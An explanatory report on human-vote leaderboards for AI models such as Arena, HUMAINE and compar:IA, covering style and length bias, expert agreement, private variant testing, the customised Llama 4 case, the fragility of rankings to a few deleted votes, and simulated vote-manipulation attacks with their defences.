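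Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the rescaling divided by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between two equally good models. The same step in bold type adds only half a percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

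Several models moved a long way when LMSYS applied all four adjustments. Models can share a place.

| Model | All prompts: before | After | Hard prompts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

These changes support the suspicion about GPT-4o mini, though ChatGPT-4o stayed first with or without the adjustment.

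Arena later added emoji and tone to the method. An AI model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of votes, perhaps because some users ask a model to insult them for fun. When Arena adjusted for emoji and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell, while Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose.

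Voters showed no clear preference for politically balanced answers. Jung and colleagues found 81 votes on disputed political or historical questions in which the user picked a winner and only one answer took a side. The one-sided answer won 54% of them, which could easily be chance with so few votes.

### Whether style is part of quality

Critics who treat style as a nuisance argue that a developer can train a model to write longer answers with more bold type without making it more accurate. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to judge deliberately flawed answers. They found that answers with factual errors scored better than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Developers also seem to regard some stylistic habits as faults. Willison noted that OpenAI had listed "Fewer emojis" as an improvement.

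But good style often helps the reader. Numbered steps make a repair easier to follow, and answers with step-by-step reasoning are both longer and more likely to be right. LMSYS itself gave the second example as a weakness of its method. If long answers win because they are better, style control takes away credit the models deserve. LMSYS also conceded that the choice of which features to adjust for is partly a matter of interpretation.

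The preference for length also varies. Jung and colleagues found that, on mathematics questions both models had answered correctly, half of the winning answers stood out for being concise and 48% for elaborating. A single weight for length averages over people and questions that call for different amounts of detail. In August 2025 Arena made unadjusted scores the default again in its web search ranking, because style affected votes differently there.

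Existing vote records can't settle the dispute because length and quality are correlated in them. An experiment could settle it by showing voters the same content with randomly assigned length and formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such experiments.

Which score is better depends on what the reader needs it for. A company that passes a model's answers straight to its customers has reason to use the unadjusted scores, since its customers will see the formatting too. A programmer whose software strips out the formatting should prefer the adjusted ones. Adjusting the scores in a public ranking also reduces what developers gain from padding. But the adjustment covers only the features someone has thought to count, so developers can still raise their scores through other features.

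### Agreement with experts

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes in 2024. They took 160 votes between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, a much weaker open model, and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5. Graduate students at Berkeley, serving as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them, looking up facts and spending three to five minutes on each pair. The crowd agreed with individual experts in 73% to 83% of cases. The experts agreed with each other in 90% of cases for the first pairing and 79% for the second. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

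These figures are weaker evidence of voters' judgment than they seem, because the models were so unevenly matched that the experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 83% to 89% of cases. If few of the experts' verdicts were ties, someone who always chose GPT-4 Turbo without reading anything would have agreed with each expert more often than the voters did. Today's leading models are much closer to each other, so the old figures are little help in judging how well voters can tell them apart.

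Jung and colleagues more recently checked votes against correct answers rather than expert opinion. They picked out mathematics questions with a definite answer, had two AI models grade the replies, and kept the 2,143 votes on which both graders agreed. In 23% of these, one reply was right and the other wrong, and users chose the right one 74% of the time. Users tended to choose the wrong reply on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts and taxes.

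With enough votes, a 74% success rate would still put the more accurate model ahead, but accuracy decided only a minority of the contests. Both replies were right in 67% of the votes, and users still picked a winner in 56% of those. These votes outnumbered votes for the only right answer by about two to one. The questions were in mathematics, where mistakes are relatively easy to check, so taste probably decides an even larger share of votes on subjects without definite answers.

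### The text ranking in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, the text ranking by Arena (2026) covered 427 models. The top 15 lay within 34 points, from Gemini 4 Carbon (High) at 1527 to Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) at 1493. At that gap, users would be expected to prefer the first to the fifteenth only 55% of the time. A copy of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) from early December 2025 showed 43 points between first and ninth place, and that gap has since narrowed to 25. Models with similar scores can differ widely in price. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), at a median cost of 24 cents per task, is 4 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash (High), which costs about 1 cent.

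None of the top 15 comes from OpenAI, although its models lead on many tests of capability. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. First place in the list in its *Models* goes to an OpenAI model released on 3 September 2026, evidently GPT-6 Astra, which joined Arena's rankings two days later. Only OpenAI and Anthropic models appear in Epoch's top ten. None of the ten is newer than 3 September, so the list may not yet include Gemini 4 and can't show whether Arena's current leaders would also lead on benchmarks.

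Some older models still rank above newer, more capable ones on Arena. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) is seventh, one point above both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Opus 4.6 joined the ranking in February 2026, and Epoch's top ten contains no model released before March. Claude Opus 5, from July, is outside Arena's top 15. A version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 is 101st, ahead of GPT-5.2 (High) at 108th and GPT-5 (High) at 113th.

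A one-point gap is within the margin of error, but the newer models still have no visible advantage over Opus 4.6. One likely reason is that an older model can already handle most of what people ask on the site, so people vote by taste. The software ranking partly fits this explanation, since GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reach 11th and 15th place there, though Opus 4.6 is still above both. Developers may also be training their newest models more for long tasks with tools than for conversation, and voters may be unable to recognise a better answer to a hard question.

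## Private testing, manipulated votes and rankings that hang on a few votes

Companies choose which of their models to enter on Arena, and Arena chooses how often each one appears and when to retire it. These choices can change a model's rank even if every voter is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) audited these choices and concluded that they favoured a few large companies.

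### The 2025 audit

The audit covered about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Arena leaves votes on unreleased models out of the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected 5,864 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025. In each one, they asked the anonymous models who had made them. Arena discards votes on such prompts, so the collection didn't affect the ranking.

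Judging by their own responses, 27 of the unreleased models were Meta's and 10 were Google's. Including Arena's separate ranking for image understanding, Meta had 43. Reka, a startup, had one, and university laboratories had none. These counts are approximate because models' responses about who made them are sometimes wrong. The three months also covered Meta's preparations for its Llama 4 models, and other companies may test just as heavily before their own launches.

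Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka's highest daily figure was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

The data are valuable because every comparison sends the developer a real user's prompt, and some later prompts repeat earlier ones. Among prompts that Arena sent to models from Cohere, where some of the researchers worked, 7.3% of those from December 2024 were sent again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts on which an AI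 model picks the better answer.

| Training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The extra data made the model better at answering the kind of prompt used on Arena without making it more knowledgeable. The experiment was small, with one training run per mixture, and no human voters judged the results.

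Singh and colleagues also found in their audit that, with no announcement, 205 models had almost stopped appearing on Arena, which had listed 47 as retired. They classed 80% of proprietary models as retired or inactive, compared with 88% of open-weight and 89% of fully open-source ones.

Retiring models can distort the rankings because users' prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was strong in Russian but was retired early never got the votes that would have raised its score. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. The researchers made up the win rates, so the simulation shows that the error can happen, but not how large it is on Arena.

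### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest score. If each copy collects 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and 35% of the votes are ties, each score has a standard error of about 9 rating points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the published score will be about 18 points too high.

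The table gives the expected error for other numbers of copies and votes.

| Copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 14 | 8 |
| 27 | 18 | 10 |
| 50 | 20 | 12 |

Ten points were worth about four places near the top of the text ranking in November 2026.

In practice, variants differ in quality as well as luck. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and luck adds random error with a standard deviation of 5, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 22 points above the average variant. About 18 of those points reflect a real preference among Arena's users, and the other 4 are luck. A rival that enters one model of average quality for its range gets neither benefit.

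Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance easily explains the gap. A developer free to choose would still have published the higher-scoring copy. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

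### Arena's reply

Arena rejected the study's main conclusions. It first argued, according to The Decoder, that testing before release helps developers find the variant people like best. In a longer reply, it disputed the study's claims one by one.

The sharpest disagreement was over the size of the gain. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the original simulation simply drew scores from a bell curve. The researchers had chosen the curve's width, which determined the result, a gain of about 100 points. Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes, and found a gain of around 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 12 points in the table above.

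Singh and colleagues later simulated individual votes and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to them. Their revised text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten. Most of the remaining difference from Arena's figure comes from what each side counts. Arena counts only the gain from luck, because it regards choosing a better variant as the benchmark working as intended. Singh and colleagues also count the gain from real differences between variants, because a competitor who tests only one model can't exploit them.

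Arena also argued that the luck disappears as new votes arrive. This is true in the long run, but it happens slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation. A 10-point error from 3,000 votes is still 6 points after 2,000 new votes, and it takes 27,000 new votes to fall to 1 point, by which time the launch publicity is over.

Arena pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues suspected that Arena had told only some developers about the option. Their counts can't establish that, because a university laboratory may have had no unreleased variants to test.

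Two other disputes were partly about wording. Arena objected that the 8.8% figure for open-source models left out open-weight models such as Llama, and gave its own figure of 40.9% for all open models. Adding the audit's 29.7% for open-weight models to the 8.8% gives 38.5%, so the actual disagreement may be small. Arena also objected that the 112% improvement from training on its data was measured on ArenaHard, not on live votes. The original abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* described the gain as "on the arena distribution", but the abstract of the conference version names ArenaHard.

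Arena said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. LMArena's policy, published on 27 May 2025, gave a new model five times the normal weight until it had 3,000 votes, and gave the top ten models three times the normal weight. Companies with many new or leading models therefore collected more data without any special arrangement.

Both sides had something at stake. Some of the paper's authors had submitted models to Arena, which the paper disclosed and Willison pointed out. Arena, in turn, depends on the goodwill of the laboratories it ranks.

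### The customised Llama 4

The clearest case of a misleading rank involved a model that voters did prefer. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the version that took second place on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download.

After users raised questions, Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that people could read the answers. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking.

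Unlike the simulations, this case involved real votes on the public ranking. Meta had tuned an experimental version of Llama 4 to give the kind of answers that win votes, and anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank got a different model. The adjustment for emoji and tone described earlier lowered the experimental version's score, so part of its appeal came from its style.

### What Arena changed

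Arena's May 2025 policy explicitly allowed developers to test several variants before release. If a company had tested more than ten at once, Arena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. According to its changelog, Arena extended this in September 2025 to any model tested anonymously. These models now carry a "preliminary" label after release until they receive enough new votes.

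Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A company may present a model on Arena shortly before general release only if it confirms in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released version. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

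Arena did not adopt their most important proposals, which were to publish the scores of all tested variants and to cap the number of variants. Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw those that do badly. The policy requires only 1,000 votes before Arena shares a result, and a score based on 1,000 votes depends more on luck than one based on 3,000. Only 20% of comparisons must be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

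Arena has also weakened its promises to share data. In May 2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July onwards, so that outsiders could reproduce the ranking. By April 2026, it was promising only "a fraction of the data" in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Outsiders can still check the method on a sample, but they need the full set of votes to check a particular model's rank.

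### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also be fragile when nobody has tried to influence it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined how few votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation. For two closely ranked models, their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between them, deletes the votes that contribute most, and refits all the scores to check whether the order changes. It can miss a smaller set of votes that would also work, but the changes it reports are certain because the refit confirms them.

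Deleting two votes from a public sample of Arena data was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each vote, one of these models had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Deleting three votes changed which model was fifth.

| Data | Judges or contest | Deletions that change the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
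| NBA basketball | Games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena, images | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web pages | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis | Matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The result for text follows from how close the two models were. If a model has 5,000 votes, deleting one surprising loss raises its score by roughly 0.15 points, so two deletions can close a lead of about 0.3 points. The margin of error at that number of votes is around 8 points, so the two models were already statistically tied. Basketball results are nearly as fragile by this measure, yet people still treat games as evidence of how good the teams are.

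The study also concerns the worst possible choice of votes to delete. Deleting two at random would almost never change the leader, and the result doesn't imply that a model in first place could easily drop to twentieth. The result is a good reason to ignore which model is first when the scores are close. Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on intervals can be sensitive too. In some data sets, one model was alone in first place until they deleted a few votes, and then it shared first place. Any rule with a sharp cut-off will have such cases near the cut-off.

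Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench held up better because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench was also fairly robust when an AI model was the judge. It also compares only six models, and they found that wider gaps between scores make a ranking harder to overturn. They recommend reducing noise in the votes by asking voters how confident they are and filtering out prompts that don't distinguish between models.

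### Careless and hostile votes

Some people vote without reading. Zhao, Rush and Goyal studied how such votes affect three models. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones could move two of the models by up to five places in the ranking, according to Huang and colleagues' account of the study.

Random votes spread evenly over all models mainly pull the scores together. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time. If one vote in ten is a coin flip, its win rate falls to 62.6% and its lead to about 90 points. The order changes only through added noise, or if random votes fall more heavily on some models than on others. Arena has evidence of careless voting, and in September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, citing arbitrary voting.

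Deliberate manipulation is more efficient. Min and colleagues calculated that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the ranking. The attacker has to know which models wrote the anonymous answers, but can look for clues in the writing style as well as for names. In tests by Fleisig and colleagues, software recognised open-weight models with a precision above 80% and proprietary models with a precision of 40% to 50%, which is still better than chance.

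In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues published the broadest study of such attacks. They used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models to simulate three kinds of manipulation, adding at most 10,000 votes or ten models.

| Weakness | Largest rise in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Votes between other models affect a model's rank | 20 places |
| Anyone can choose what to ask about | 15 places |
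| Adding models changes the ranks of existing ones | 15 places |
| Open prompts and added models together | 45 places |

The first and third weaknesses arise because Bradley-Terry scores behave like a Borda count. The second arises when voters deliberately exploit the effect of the prompt mix. It is especially hard to police because every vote can be honest. A supporter who asks only about a model's best subject distorts the overall ranking even if they always pick the answer they prefer.

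These are the largest rises. Adding models typically raised the favoured model by one to seven places, and in the combined attack only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places. The models that rose most easily were just below a cluster of rivals with slightly higher scores.

For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues tested this only in a simulation, which leaves out Arena's filters and assumes that the attacker can identify the models when necessary. They found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes in the ranking, so small rankings are the easiest to manipulate. Raising a model two or three places took up to 2% of the votes. That would be about 180,000 votes in Arena's text ranking as it stood in November 2026, but only about 1,000 in the French ranking of December 2025. Min and colleagues' much lower figure probably reflects how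 few votes it takes to swap models that are almost tied.

Rankings can also shift without any cheating. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one company's family of models from the real votes, other models moved by up to four places relative to each other. Part of this was random variation from having fewer votes, but removing some families had a larger effect than deleting votes at random could produce.

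### Defences and their costs

Arena's safeguards in 2025 included bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address and a delay before publishing scores. These make it hard for one person to cast thousands of votes, but do less to stop a group of people who each cast a few. Requiring a verified account would help more, but it would drive away some of the casual visitors who supply most of the votes, and people may be less willing to ask private questions under their own names.

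Fleisig and colleagues also propose looking for voters whose choices always benefit the same model. This filter may discard honest people with strong tastes, and an attacker can evade it by mixing in ordinary votes. They also suggest stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting, since attackers want to vote only when doing so serves their aim. But users with no opinion would then have to vote anyway, which adds noise.

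A site can correct for one-sided prompts by sorting prompts into groups and giving each group a fixed weight, so that a surge in questions on one subject no longer changes the overall score. Someone then has to choose the groups and their weights. A few false votes also have more effect in a small group with a large weight.

The ranking formula can also be changed. Fleisig and colleagues tested a version that gives more weight to wins by models with strong head-to-head records. The largest rise gained by adding models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The new weights also changed the ranking when nobody was cheating.

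A simpler protection against added models is to limit how many similar ones a company can submit at once. Singh and colleagues asked for such a limit to prevent developers from picking their luckiest score. Developers would get less early feedback, and Arena would sell less testing. Arena's policy still allows as many variants as its system can handle.

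## Recruited panels, specialists and judge models

The people who run a ranking can choose its raters instead of taking whoever visits a website. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, has members of the general public compare models. Other rankings use ratings from French speakers, users of a company's chat service or people who need a dataset analysed. Arena now also publishes some scores that an AI model predicts before people have voted.

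### HUMAINE, a paid panel

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, Prolific's ranking, for which 23,404 participants in the UK and the US compared 28 models. The researchers recruited participants for 22 groups: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, supporters of five parties in the UK, and Democrats, Republicans and independents in the US. One person could count towards several groups, and each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

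Participants chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they compared the models on four qualities: task performance and reasoning, communication style, conversational flow, and trust, ethics and safety. They also picked an overall winner, and could declare a tie on any of the five comparisons. The four qualities came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 scales, many of which measured much the same thing. Sessions typically took 15 minutes, and participants earned £9 an hour.

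The ranking uses an extended Bradley-Terry formula. For a given rater, model A's lead over model B is

η = (a − b) + (g_A − g_B)

where a and b are the models' general scores, and each g combines a model's adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of a win and a tie are

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

The number ν measures how readily people call a tie. When ν is 2, half the votes between two evenly matched models will be ties. The fit pulls every group's adjustments towards zero unless the votes give good evidence of a difference, so that chance results in one group aren't mistaken for distinctive tastes.

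Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the panel's true favourite. It ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of fixed benchmarks.

Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. The groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much. But many models in the lower part of the table had nearly equal scores, so a small change in preference can move them several places.

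Rankings also varied by country. By June 2026 HUMAINE covered 51 models, and Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that DeepSeek's models and the flagship of Alibaba's Qwen series ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while the reverse was true for Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models. Yet age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judged. Both findings can hold because a small difference in preferences can change a ranking. If 52% of Americans and 48% of Britons prefer model A to model B, knowing a voter's nationality barely helps predict their choice, but A still leads in the US and trails in the UK.

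The panel's votes are weak evidence about safety. Participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. Most asked for information on subjects such as health, sport or cooking, and such conversations rarely give a model a chance to misbehave. Prolific also found that a single underlying factor explained 65% of the variation in the five ratings, so participants seem mostly to have repeated one general impression across all five.

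Prolific also had an AI model score the conversations for flattery and other features. Between two equally strong models, an answer that scored one standard deviation higher for flattery won about 53% of the votes (odds of 1.12 to 1). An answer that scored one standard deviation higher for achieving the user's goal won about 56%. Removing the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence barely changed the ranking. The larger danger is in training, because a developer who pools all the votes without allowing for each model's strength will reward flattery more than twice as much as the voters did.

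Unlike Arena's volunteers, the panel's members have known ages and backgrounds and must hold a conversation before they vote. But they have less at stake than people who open a chatbot because they need help. Someone deciding whether to take two medicines together has a reason to check the answer, while a participant who picks health as a topic is paid about £2.25 whether or not they check it. An AI model rated 92.6% of the conversations as having achieved their purpose, so there were few outright failures for participants to notice.

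### Reweighting a panel to match the population

Post-stratification corrects a sample in which some groups are too large and others too small. The researcher calculates a result for each group, then averages the results using the groups' shares of the population. Suppose a panel has too few older people, and they disagree with younger people about models A and B:

| Age | Share of panel | Share of population | Prefer A to B |
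|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 80% | 60% | 56% |
| 55 and over | 20% | 40% | 38% |

In the panel, A's share of the votes is

0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 38% = 52.4%

With the population's shares, it is

0.6 × 56% + 0.4 × 38% = 48.8%

and B takes the lead. In effect, each older person's vote now counts double and each younger person's counts three quarters. This costs some precision, since 1,000 votes with these weights are worth about as much as 800 unweighted ones.

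HUMAINE applies the same idea to scores. It averages each model's adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics using census shares, then adds the result to the model's general score. This assumes that the effects add up, so that being over 55 shifts a Conservative's preferences as much as a Labour supporter's. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on how often people called ties. It held well for age and politics in the US. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, the tie rate in one combination was 8.5 percentage points from the prediction, but some combinations had few observations, such as 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK.

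Reweighting can't correct for a group with no one on the panel. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the panel, so a missing group's weight is undefined. If the missing group makes up 20% of the population and 55% of everyone else prefers model A, the share of the whole population that prefers A could be anywhere from 44% to 64%. Recruiting more people from the other groups doesn't narrow that range. Researchers usually merge the missing group with a similar one, for example by counting people over 80 with those in their sixties, but this works only if the two groups would vote alike.

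Everyone in HUMAINE had signed up for paid online studies. A retired person who does this is probably more comfortable with computers than most people of the same age. Weighting votes to match the census makes that person's vote count for more but doesn't correct for this difference. Arena can't reweight its public votes this way without knowing its voters' ages and backgrounds.

### Other publics, other leaders

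The French government runs compar:IA, a blind-vote site that opened to the public in October 2024. Its users are volunteers, like Arena's, but mostly French-speaking members of the general public. By February 2026 the site had collected over 250,000 votes, according to *compar:IA* (2026), and about 89% of its data was in French. That gave it roughly four times as many French votes as Arena's French ranking had two months earlier.

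The three rankings had different leaders in the summer of 2026. The Arena results come from LNT's *The World’s Best AI Models Have a New King*, and the French results come from compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*.

| Ranking | Date | Near the top | Highest Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | July | Anthropic, 1st to 5th | Claude Fable 5, 1st |
| HUMAINE | June | Google, 1st to 3rd | Claude Fable 5, 4th |
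| compar:IA | 16 June | Mistral, 2nd and 3rd | A model from February 2026, 6th |

Part of the difference comes from the models included, since the French ranking did not yet have Claude Fable 5. The conversations also differ. Software and AI make up about 30% of Arena's prompts, whereas technical assistance made up only 2.4% of the conversations that Petrova and colleagues analysed. The leaders' exact ranks are also uncertain, as the model in first place on compar:IA could have ranked as low as eighth.

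Formatting explains Mistral's success in France better than national loyalty does, because voters don't know which model wrote each answer. An earlier ranking that put Mistral Medium 3.1 first drew considerable criticism, aivancity reported. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 French votes and adjusted the scores for bold type, headings, lists, emoji and code blocks. After the adjustment, the Mistral models in second and third place fell to 15th and 24th. Between equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type won about 54% of the votes.

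French voters also noticed vocabulary, not just layout, and they could do so only by reading the answers. After adjusting for length and formatting, Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with a more varied vocabulary won about as often as answers with more bold type had. The adjusted rankings matched outside benchmarks no more convincingly than the raw ones, so the researchers recommend publishing both.

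compar:IA says that its ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and not the accuracy of the answers. Its table bears this out. An open model with 26 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, ranked 11th, while a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion, released in the same month, ranked 38th. By the site's estimates, the DeepSeek model uses about a hundred times as much energy for the same amount of text.

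Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, collects votes during ordinary conversations. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that lets users choose among many models and occasionally offers to compare the next answer with one from another model. Users can decline before they see either answer. If they accept, the conversation continues from the answer they prefer. They are judging answers to questions they were already asking, so they have more reason to care than people in a paid session. But users who decline leave no vote, and they may be the ones in the greatest hurry.

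These users are more geographically spread out than Prolific's panel, with 32% in Asia and 20% in Europe, but they are not typical of the public. Their median age is 31, only 7.4% are 55 or over, and about 89% have a college education or are getting one. In September 2025 they ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second.

That order depends on style control. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the unadjusted ranking, as it did in HUMAINE, which does not adjust for style. It fell to fourth when Scale AI adjusted for length, formatting and loading time. Users favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay for careful thought. They also favoured longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Prolific found no preference for length in its panel, but it used an AI model's rating of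 wordiness rather than a word count.

Scale AI lists only publicly available models and does not give outsiders the votes behind the ranking. These policies make it harder for developers to tune a model to the voters or to publish only the variant that happened to score highest out of many, both of which critics found on Arena. But without the votes, nobody outside the company can recalculate the scores.

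### Votes on data-science reports

Specialists may notice faults that the general public misses, but they are scarce and their time is expensive. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a site that attracted people with specialised work by analysing their own data. A user uploads a dataset, describes the task and selects one model. The site adds a second model, hides both names and runs the two analyses. Each analysis takes about 12 minutes on average and produces a report of about 13 pages. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

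Claude Opus 5 came first, 133 rating points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that users would prefer it to Sol 68% of the time. The 95% interval for the lead ran from 73 to 196 points, so about 2,000 votes were enough to identify a clear leader. In Arena's text ranking of November 2026, Claude Opus 5 was outside the top 15, where scores were close together. Evidently, some differences between models show up in long technical tasks but not in short conversations.

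Among users who gave reasons for their choice, 61% said the winning report was more complete, 49% said it was more accurate and 32% said it had better charts. GPT-5.6 Sol, not Claude Opus 5, led among the votes that cited accuracy. With the models' strength and other features held equal, reports with more figures or more tables were more likely to win, but those with longer text were not.

Sun and colleagues gave 500 of the pairs to three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Xiaomi, to compare how presentation and correctness affect the choices of people and judge models. Each judge's choices matched the human vote about two thirds of the time. People picked the report with more figures in 70% of cases, compared with 57% for the judges.

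In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs, while the judges chose it in 25 to 29. In one analysis of survival times, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other report. Two gave as reasons that it dealt properly with subjects whose outcome was still unknown when the study ended, and that it didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

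This comparison favours the judges, because their verdicts determined which report counted as more correct. A fairer test would have statisticians check the reports independently. The sample is also small, and 15 out of 37 is consistent with people choosing at random. Still, the result suggests that owning a dataset doesn't make someone able, or willing, to audit the statistics. Users who want a quick view of their results may look at the charts and never check the method.

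DSArena's users have more at stake than paid raters because they need to use the report. But they are self-selected and have cast few votes, and the ranking covers only 12 models, so it can't guide someone choosing among hundreds.

### Predicting votes with AutoEval

Collecting people's votes on a new model takes days. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score in under an hour. AutoEval uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of past votes. Developers use this kind of model to score answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

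To score a new model, Arena has it answer real prompts that other models have already answered. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference between the scores into a probability that a user would prefer the new model's answer. Arena feeds these probabilities into its usual calculation alongside real votes on other models. It labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

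Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released later. The scores had a correlation above 0.98 with the rankings from live votes. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over 10 points, and always when the gap was over 15. It also predicted individual votes 8% to 10% more accurately than ordinary judge models such as GPT-5.

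Those results make AutoEval useful for separating strong models from weak ones, but much less useful for ranking the top models, since neighbouring models there are usually only a few points apart.

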